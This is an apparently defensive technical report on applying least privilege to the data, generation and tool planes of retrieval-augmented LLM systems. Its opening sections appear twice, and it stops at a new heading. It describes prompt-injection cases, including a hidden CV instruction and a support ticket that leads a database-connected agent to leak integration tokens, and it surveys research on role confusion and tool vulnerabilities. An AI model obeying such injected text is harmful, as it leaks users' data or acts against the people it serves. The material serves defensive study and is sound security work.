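# Least privilege for the data, generation and tool planes of retrieval-augmented LLM systems

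## The three planes and why one prompt can cross them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model (LLM) answers questions using a prompt that includes passages fetched from a document store. Retrieval lets the model use information beyond its training and the user's input, such as a company's manuals, contracts or last week's price list, without retraining. Many RAG systems also let the model call tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email or change a record. Such a system therefore needs permissions for its documents, instructions and tools. Least privilege is the principle that each component should have only the permissions its current task needs.

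### From document to answer

During ingestion, before anyone asks a question, software collects documents, extracts their text and cuts it into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An encoder (usually a small model) turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The system stores the vectors in an index, often with a record of who owns each source document.

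When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the nearest chunks. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write this step as

R(q, D) = Top_k({σ(E(q), E(D_i))}),

where q is the question, D the collection of documents, E the encoder, σ a measure of similarity and k the number of passages to return. The model F then produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where P is the developer's instruction prompt.

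The formula treats the question, passages and instructions as three separate inputs. In a typical system, though, application code pastes them into a template, and the model receives one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

Tools add a loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tool definitions and outputs a structured call, which the host, the ordinary program around the model, executes. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model may then answer or make another call. When a customer asks a support assistant about a late refund, the system might retrieve the refund policy, call an order-lookup tool and write a reply. The application then displays the reply, perhaps with links or images.

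### Three planes

For the purpose of setting permissions, it helps to sort all of this into three planes.

| Plane | What belongs to it | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The document collection, its index and any stored memory | Add, replace or delete a document; rebuild the index; search; fetch a chunk; read or write a memory |
| Generation | Prompt templates, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), model settings, prompt assembly and the display of answers | Edit a template; switch model; choose what enters the prompt; render links and images |
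| Tool | The functions the model can call, with their arguments and credentials | Register a tool; call it; fill in its arguments; attach a credential |

Some operations involve two planes. When the model calls a search tool, the call belongs to the tool plane and reading the data belongs to the data plane, so the limits of both should apply.

The division into three planes is an engineering choice, and others have divided the system differently. Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026), in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use eleven modules with eight attack surfaces, which suits a catalogue of attacks. They mark two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter the system and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt. In the three-plane scheme, outside text enters the data plane at ingestion and passes from there into the generation plane at prompt assembly.

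Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides an agent's surroundings into reasoning, network, identity, endpoint and data planes. Despite its name, the reasoning plane is a policy checker outside the model. It compares each proposed action with the agent's plan, the session history and the chain of people and programs that delegated the authority, and the other four planes carry out its decision. Tallam's data plane is much like the one in this report, since it narrows what an agent may retrieve before retrieval happens. This report's tool plane is split across Tallam's network, identity and endpoint planes.

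The larger difference is that this report gives templates and display their own plane. Tallam considered a separate model plane but rejected it because the architecture governs what an agent may do, not what a model can be induced to write. That boundary is sensible for general agents, but what the model writes matters more in a RAG system, because whoever edits a system prompt changes every later answer, and a displayed answer can carry data to the wrong reader.

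### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the instruction arrives inside content that the system reads. In a RAG system, that content is usually a retrieved chunk.

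David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, a comparison that comes easily to web developers. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. An LLM has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

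Chat systems do mark stretches of the sequence with role tags such as "user" or "tool output", and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these roles internally. They wrapped identical web text in five different role tags and trained a classifier to read the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the "reasoning" role with the correct tags and 83% with no tags at all. When the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85%, which shows that their style had overridden the tag.

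The same pattern appeared in text that sounded like a user but carried a tool-output tag, which is roughly the position of a hostile retrieved chunk. The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Could better training remove the confusion? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Suppose someone must guess from a representation inside the model whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest achievable error is

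P = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Instructions and documents share words like "you", "write" and "should", and the model gives each word the same input vector wherever it occurs. TV is therefore below 1 at the input, and some error is unavoidable. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%, which is too high if an attacker can try a few hundred times.

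The argument is weaker for deeper layers, which combine each word with its position and surroundings and could in principle recover where it came from. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the two kinds of text still overlap there. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible for the models they tested, but it might not hold for a future design. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model, such as permissions, decides whether a tool call or a memory write may go ahead.

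Markers around retrieved text and warnings in the system prompt are useful engineering practice, but they don't create a hard security boundary (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In tests from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attackers that learn from each failure broke defences that had looked strong against fixed lists of attacks, and no model resisted every attempt.

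Designers should therefore set permissions on the assumption that the model may follow an attacker's instructions. David C equates the potential harm with whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and calls for deterministic safeguards that do not depend on an LLM. Training and filters can make injections less likely to succeed, and permissions limit what the successful ones can do.

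Without such a cap, an attacker could exploit a service account that holds the credentials for all three planes by placing a paragraph in one document. Retrieval copies the paragraph into the prompt. If the model follows it, the next output may be a search through another customer's files or a call that issues a refund. If a tool can write to the store that holds the templates, the output may be an edit to the instructions for every later user. Each service accepts the request because it carries a valid credential, so the attack can succeed while every component works as its developers built it.

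### Two principles and a deputy

The remedies are older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of these, least privilege, says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. They wanted this mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

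Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. In a RAG system, a login check at the start of a conversation does not cover the search in its tenth turn. The system should check authority at the index on every search, at the template store on every edit, and in the host before it executes each tool call from the model.

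Both principles depend on knowing whose authority a request uses. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of authority a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. A service account shared by all customers is a single principal, so if the database receives only that identity, none of its access rules can distinguish one customer's request from another's.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows how a program can go wrong when it acts on authority from more than one source. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

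The user had no permission to overwrite that file, and overwriting it was not part of the compiler's job. The compiler had one authority from its user and another from its own licence, with no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's colleagues first added a system call to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify an object and grant access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

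A RAG system is in much the same position as the compiler. The user makes a request, the system acts with the service account's permissions, and a retrieved chunk may determine the target. Tran and colleagues cite a case in which a RAG workflow in Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asks, the model that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

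The parallel with Hardy's compiler is limited because the compiler could be repaired, whereas David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable". Capabilities, or any other permission scheme, therefore have to constrain the LLM from outside. Under one simple rule that David C passes on, a model's privileges drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Applying the rule requires tracking which text came from whom.

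### Why least privilege is harder here

The developer of an ordinary program fixes its function in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app's developer selects permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read because its task comes from a plain-language request, so the right permissions are known only once the request is made.

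One example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the agent's context now contains text from the page, which an attacker may have written, so a system that works out new permissions from that context may let the attacker influence them. Clearing the context before setting new permissions is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned.

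The same action can also be appropriate for one request and excessive for another, as *SkillScope* (2026) observes of the packaged skills that developers give to agents. Designers cannot rely on the model to choose the least privileged tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, in a test of 11 LLM agents over 544 scenarios, six picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have sufficed.

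*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions are easier to limit to a single task for agents than for employees. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a permission set when it assigns the work, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for an agent's scope to follow its current task and adjust as the task evolves.

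I would not read these positions as contradictory, because their difficulty depends on how open-ended the tasks are.

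## The three planes and why one prompt can cross them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model (LLM) answer questions using passages fetched from a document store and added to its prompt. The model can then use a company's manuals, contracts or last week's price list without being retrained. Many RAG systems also let the model call tools, which are functions that look up an order, send an email or change a record. Such a system therefore needs permissions for its documents, instructions and tools. Least privilege is the principle that each component should hold only the permissions its current task needs.

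### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a step called ingestion collects documents, extracts their text and splits it into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An encoder (usually a small model) turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores the vectors in an index, often with a note of who owns the source document.

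When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever looks for the nearest chunks. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write this step as

R(q, D) = Top_k({σ(E(q), E(D_i))}),

where q is the question, D the collection of documents, E the encoder, σ a measure of similarity and k the number of passages to return. The model F then produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where P is the developer's instruction prompt.

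The formula has three separate inputs: the question, the passages and the instructions. But in a typical system, application code pastes all three into a template, and the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it reads and writes.

Tools add a loop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how the model receives a list of tool definitions and emits a structured call, which the host (the program around the model) executes. The host adds the result to the prompt, and the model may then answer or make another call. For instance, when a customer asks a support assistant about a late refund, the system might retrieve the refund policy, call an order-lookup tool and write a reply. The application then displays the reply, perhaps with links or images.

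### Three planes

For the purpose of setting permissions, it helps to sort all of this into three planes.

| Plane | What belongs to it | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The document collection, its index and any stored memory | Add, replace or delete a document; rebuild the index; search; fetch a chunk; read or write a memory |
| Generation | Prompt templates, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), model settings, prompt assembly and the display of answers | Edit a template; switch model; choose what enters the prompt; render links and images |
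| Tool | The functions the model can call, with their arguments and credentials | Register a tool; call it; fill in its arguments; attach a credential |

Some operations involve two planes. If the model searches by calling a tool, the call belongs to the tool plane and reading the data belongs to the data plane, so the limits of both should apply.

The three-plane division is an engineering choice, and others have divided the system differently. In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) use eleven modules with eight attack surfaces, which suits a catalogue of attacks. They mark two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter the system and one where retrieved passages enter the prompt. In the three-plane scheme, outside text enters the data plane at the first boundary, during ingestion, and then the generation plane at the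 second, during prompt assembly.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides an agent's surroundings into reasoning, network, identity, endpoint and data planes. Despite its name, the reasoning plane is a policy checker outside the model. It compares each proposed action with the agent's plan, the session history and the chain of people and programs that delegated the authority, and the other four planes carry out its decision. Tallam's data plane does much the same job as this report's, since it narrows what an agent may retrieve before retrieval happens. This report's tool plane is split across Tallam's network, identity and endpoint planes.

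The larger difference is that templates and display have their own plane here. Tallam considered a separate model plane and rejected it because the architecture governs what an agent may do, not what a model can be induced to write. That boundary is sensible for general agents, but it leaves out more that matters in a RAG system, where anyone who edits a system prompt changes every later answer and a displayed answer can itself expose data to the wrong reader.

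### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system directly. Security researchers call this indirect injection because the instruction arrives inside content that the system reads. In a RAG system, that content is usually a retrieved chunk.

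David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece to warn against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, a comparison web developers easily make. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. An LLM has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

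Chat systems mark parts of the sequence with role tags such as "user" or "tool output", and developers train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how these tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in five different role tags and trained a classifier to identify the role from the activations. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% for the "reasoning" role with the correct tags and 83% with no tags at all. When the researchers tagged the entire conversation as user text, those passages still scored 85% because their style overrode the tag.

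They found the same pattern in text that read like a user's message but carried a tool-output tag, much like a hostile chunk. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most.

Could better training remove the confusion? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot do so completely. Suppose someone must guess from a representation inside the model whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest achievable error is

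P = ½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Instructions and documents share words like "you", "write" and "should", and the model gives each word the same input vector wherever it occurs. TV is therefore below 1 at the input, and some error is unavoidable. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of only 1%, but an attacker can search for the cases in that 1%.

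The argument is weaker for deeper layers, which combine each word with its position and surroundings and could in principle recover where it came from. Pant and colleagues assume, without deriving it, that the two kinds of text still overlap there. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible for the models they tested, but it might not hold for future designs. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which a mechanism outside the model, such as permissions, decides whether a tool call or a memory write may go ahead.

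System-prompt warnings and markers around retrieved text are still useful engineering practice, but they create no hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). In tests from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), attackers that learn from each failure have broken defences that looked strong against fixed lists of attacks, and no model has resisted every attempt.

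Designers should therefore set permissions as if the model may obey the attacker. David C equates the potential harm with whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools, and calls for deterministic safeguards that do not depend on an LLM. Training and filters can lower the chance that an injection works, while permissions limit what a successful injection can do.

Without such a cap, one service account may hold the credentials for all three planes. If an attacker places a paragraph in one document, retrieval can copy it into the prompt. If the model follows it, the next output may be a search through another customer's files or a call that issues a refund. Where a tool can write to the store that holds the templates, the output may be an edit to the instructions for every later user. Every component works as its developers built it, and each service accepts the request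 because it carries a valid credential.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The remedies predate language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

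Complete mediation requires the system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. In a RAG system, a login check at the start of a conversation does not cover the search in its tenth turn. The checks belong at the index on every search, at the template store on every edit, and in the host before it executes each tool call from the model.

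Both principles depend on knowing whose authority a request uses. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of authority a principal and describe it as the unit of accountability. A service account shared by all customers is a single principal, so a database that receives only that account's name cannot distinguish one customer's requests from another's, whatever its access rules.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can go wrong when it acts on more than one authority. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information with debugging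 output.

The compiler held one authority from its user and another from its own licence, and had no way to specify which it was using. Engineers first added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both designate an object and grant access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

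A RAG system is in much the same position as the compiler. The user makes the request, the service account provides the permissions, and a retrieved chunk may supply the target. Tran and colleagues cite a case in which a RAG workflow in Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who asks, the model that selects the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

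The parallel is limited because engineers can repair a conventional confused deputy, whereas David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable". Capabilities, or any other permission scheme, have to constrain the model from outside. David C relays one simple rule for this: while a model processes a party's text, its privileges drop to that party's. Applying the rule requires tracking which party each piece of text came from.

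### Why least privilege is harder here

The developer of an ordinary program fixes its function in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app's developer selects permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read because its task comes from a plain-language request, so the right permissions are known only once the request is made.

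Their example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the agent's context now contains text from the page, which an attacker may have written, so a system that works out new permissions from that context may let the attacker influence them. Clearing the context first is secure, but the agent loses what it had gathered.

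The same action can also be appropriate for one request and excessive for another, as *SkillScope* (2026) observes of the packaged skills that developers give to agents. Designers cannot rely on the model to choose the least privileged tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 LLM agents over 544 scenarios, in which six picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less privileged one would have sufficed.

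*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents make one part of the problem easier. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute a permission set when it assigns the work, and the agent cannot misuse a credential it never received. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for an agent's scope to follow its current task and adjust as the task evolves.

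How well this works depends on how open-ended the tasks are. A general browser agent may receive any request, but a RAG system for customer support has a known document collection, a short list of tools and a few common kinds of request. Its designer can therefore set an upper limit on each plane's privileges before deployment, and software can narrow that limit for each request. That software should work from the signed-in user's identity and the original request, and should never read retrieved text.

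## Listing what one hostile text can reach

Before setting an upper limit on each plane, a designer needs to know what the system already allows. Five steps give the answer:

1. List every source of text that an outsider can influence.
2. List every operation on each plane.
3. Record the credential behind each operation.
4. Mark the operations that model output can trigger.
5. Add up the worst-case damage, meaning the most an attacker could read, change or send if the model obeyed every hostile instruction.

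In a hypothetical example, a company runs a support assistant for 20 business customers. One index holds 2,000 document chunks for each customer, 40,000 in all. The assistant has 12 prompt templates and 15 tools, and a single service account holds the permissions for everything. Someone with a customer's login files a ticket that contains hostile text.

### Text that outsiders can influence

The list starts with the ticket but usually includes other sources. Customers upload documents, send attachments and type delivery notes into order records, and a tool may fetch web pages. If the assistant keeps summaries of past conversations, something a customer typed in March can return to the prompt in June.

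*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates the source of a text from the medium that delivers it. An attacker who doesn't control a search engine can still publish a page that it indexes. The paper also still counts text as attacker-controlled after the host has saved its own copy. By that rule, a chunk in the company's own index is outside text if a customer wrote the document it came from.

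They rate each path from a source to the model on four points:

- whether the text arrives intact or only as a summary or extract
- whether anyone can supply it, or only someone with an account or local access
- whether it can hold free text, or only identifiers and fixed options
- whether anything filters it on the way

The hostile ticket rates high on three of these and medium on access, because its author needs a login. An order-status field with five permitted values rates low on the third point because it cannot hold an instruction.

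Only that third point is a good reason to remove a source from a worst-case list. Attackers who adapt get past filters, and a summary of hostile text can repeat the instruction hidden in it. The summary is still tainted text, which means anything an attacker may have written or influenced and anything the model derives from it.

Designers often have to make these judgements about tools whose code they cannot see. Many tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that lets an AI application find and call functions on other programs, known as MCP servers. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry offered a remote connection but no software package or link to source code.

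Their program, MCPSEC, therefore works from tool names, descriptions and parameters alone. They ran it on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, then built controlled attacks to see which tools passed hostile instructions to a model. The attacks confirmed 95 tools as vulnerable, and MCPSEC had flagged 94 of them, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. It flagged 143 tools in total, of which 132 passed outside data to the model without sanitising it. Some of the 49 flagged tools that the attacks did not confirm may be false alarms, but the researchers also left out tools that they could not test safely, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Some false alarms are acceptable in a first pass, because a needless row in the list wastes only a few minutes, while a missing one can hide an attack path.

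### Operations, credentials and triggers

The second step starts from a list of operations rather than a catalogue of known attacks, because an operation belongs on the list whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. The catalogue that Nouyep and colleagues compiled from 43 publications lists 38 attacks on RAG systems, but none is specific to the orchestration surface, where the system takes actions. A designer who worked only from that catalogue could miss much of the tool plane.

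*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends that every tool declare its scope, inputs, outputs, side effects and risk level. Those five make good columns, and steps three and four add the account the tool uses and whether the model can trigger it. The row for the support assistant's refund tool would show that it can act on any order, takes an order number and amount, returns a confirmation, can pay out up to €5,000 and is high risk. It would also show that the tool uses a shared service account and that the model can trigger it.

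It also helps to record whether each tool brings in outside text, reads private data or sends data out. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers by these three capabilities. They judged 1,062 tools (8.7%) and 370 servers (27.2%) to be usable in attacks that steal private data. The server figure matters more to designers because they usually connect a whole server at a time. Five servers picked at random would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 370.

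In the credential column, the designer should list every action the service allows the account to perform, including those outside the account's intended purpose, because the service accepts any permitted request that carries the credential.

The fourth step is to identify which operations the host will carry out because the model's output requests them. These normally include searches, tool calls, memory writes and the display of links or images. They do not include an index rebuild that an administrator starts from a separate account.

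The model usually chooses the arguments too. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and of the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools the model can use, but by default none of them checks the values in a call, such as the amount or the receiving account, against a policy before running it. In a test with a mock merchant system, LangChain's normal code accepted a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The audit does not cover checks that Stripe may make on its own servers. Still, a designer making the list should assume that the attacker picks every argument, unless the designer can identify a specific check.

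### Adding up the damage

The support assistant allows 20 tool calls a session. If the model spends all of them on refunds, the loss is

20 calls × €5,000 = €100,000.

The search tool sets no limit on the number of results, and the service account can read every customer's documents, so an attacker could read all 40,000 chunks. One of the 15 tools updates records and accepts any table name. The service account can write to both the index and the templates, which are in the same database.

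| Plane | Read | Change | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All 40,000 chunks, from 20 customers | Any entry in the index | Copied data, placed in a chunk that the attacker can later retrieve |
| Generation | All 12 templates | All 12 templates, and through them every later answer | Anything in the prompt, through the displayed reply and its links |
| Tool | Order and account records | Refunds of up to €100,000 a session | Emails to any address |

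Each cell is a separate maximum, because a call used for a search cannot also issue a refund. Capping search results would lower the first cell for a single session but would not change whose documents are exposed. With ten results per search, 20 searches return at most 200 chunks, but the attacker's instructions can influence which chunks are returned, and the next session can fetch more.

The "Change" column needs the most care because an edited template, unlike a refund, can affect later sessions. Suppose the hostile ticket causes the model to write a similar instruction into the index, and retrieval then brings it into 50 other sessions. Each session has its own 20 calls, so the ceiling on refunds rises from €100,000 to €5.1 million. A lasting change to the index or templates should therefore count as access to every session it can influence before someone removes it.

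These amounts are not multiplied by the chance that an attack works, because that chance depends heavily on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time and 15 flagship models 19%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. A company that switched to a cheaper model could see its expected damage rise sharply without changing any permission. Zhang and colleagues likewise define a vulnerability by whether hostile text can reach the model, because success rates vary with the model and the wording of the attack.

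The drawback of a worst-case count is that it gives an attack nobody has managed the same weight as one that works regularly. Likelihood is useful for deciding which of two similarly damaging operations to restrict first, but it is a poor reason to leave an operation off the list.

### A support ticket and a privileged credential

In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a very similar attack on a real product, Supabase's MCP server, which lets an AI agent query the Postgres databases that Supabase hosts. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's description. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database with a credential called service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see. One ticket contains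 instructions to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the agent complies, the attacker can read the tokens in their own support conversation.

This would take very few rows in the inventory. The outside source is the ticket, the operation is running a database query, the credential is service_role, and the agent's output triggers the query. The write to the ticket belongs under both "Change" and "Send", because the attacker can read the row it adds. A reviewer who looked for leaks only among email and web tools would miss this leak.

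Supabase responded that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which reports no known case of a customer losing data this way and rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. According to the company, the database still enforces its rules, though an MCP server may operate at a higher privilege, "as was this case". The two accounts are largely compatible, since the rules were in force but the agent's credential was exempt from them. That exemption is what matters for the credential column.

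The company had already tried putting warnings around query results and using classifiers to look for dangerous content, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It now mainly recommends never connecting an agent directly to production data. Following this advice would replace the real customer records in the "Read" column with test data.

Supabase's documentation recommends a smaller step, read-only mode, which runs queries through a database user that cannot write. The developer has to switch it on. Willison notes that it would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out in this scenario. It leaves the "Read" column unchanged, though, and Supabase still treats prompt injection as the main concern in that mode. If the agent can also send email or fetch a web address, the tokens can still leak that way.

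Many applications that call tools ask the user to approve each call. Supabase recommends keeping this setting on, but warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a request may be off screen. A cautious designer would first count what a hostile text can reach as if the user approved every call, then note separately which operations require approval.

The demonstration used a database that General Analysis had set up, so it doesn't show how often such attacks happen, only that such an attack is possible with ordinary components. Supabase's documentation page *Model context protocol (MCP)* describes almost the same ticket attack as a risk for developers to consider.

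### What the list usually misses

A list made from tool names misses operations that the model can reach indirectly. None of the support assistant's 15 tools is called "edit template", so a reviewer could easily overlook that the record-update tool can edit templates. It is more reliable to start from the credential, take each operation the service account is allowed to perform, and look for any tool whose arguments could trigger it.

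Background jobs create other indirect routes. Nouyep and colleagues identify three internal parts of a RAG system, including document preprocessing and vector indexing, that have no entry point of their own but can be attacked through earlier stages. If the company indexes closed tickets every night so that the assistant can use old cases, any tool that adds a note to a ticket can also write to the index, with a few hours' delay.

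Tool labels can also be misleading. Datadog Security Labs found that Anthropic's reference MCP server for Postgres, since archived, offered read-only access but had a vulnerability that allowed arbitrary SQL statements. Such a flaw cannot change the data if the server logs in as a database user without write permission. Otherwise, the "Change" column should include everything that user can change, regardless of the tool's description.

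Credentials shared between services cause a different gap. If the support assistant's account also runs a monthly billing report, someone may give the account access to invoices for the report, and the assistant gains that access too. Nobody thinks to review the assistant because it hasn't been changed. The designer should list every service that uses each credential and treat any new permission as a change to all of them.

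Some of those services may have no official owner. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for a script or assistant that can call tools but that the organisation has never registered. Shadow agents often use a shared key, in which case the logs show only the key. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording, for every agent, which tools it can call, which data sources can influence it, which further agents it can create and who is accountable for it.

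Stored secrets extend the reach further. The attack in the Supabase scenario targeted a table of integration tokens, which usually give access to other services. A reviewer who finds keys or passwords in the readable data has to add everything they unlock to the list, then check what can be reached from there.

Even a complete list goes out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an application using MCP fetches each server's list of tools at startup, so new tools become available without a redeployment. The support assistant could pass its review with 15 tools on Monday and restart with 16 on Tuesday. An existing tool can also get a new description or argument.

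One remedy is to block whatever the reviewer has not seen. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that sits between the application and its MCP servers. When a server adds a tool, or changes a tool's description or parameters, the program hides that tool from the model until a person approves it. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server. This catches changes to what a server declares, but it would miss a change to the code behind the same description or a new permission on the service account.

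Surapani and colleagues suggest a stricter approach as a direction for research. The system would compute a digest (a short code that changes whenever its input changes) from the system prompt, model identifier, tool list and memory state, and tie the agent's credentials to it. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorised the new configuration. Memory changes constantly in normal use, so a practical version for the support assistant might cover only the templates, tools and account permissions. It might also require someone to recount the worst-case damage after a change before the assistant could run again.

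## Limiting what retrieval may read

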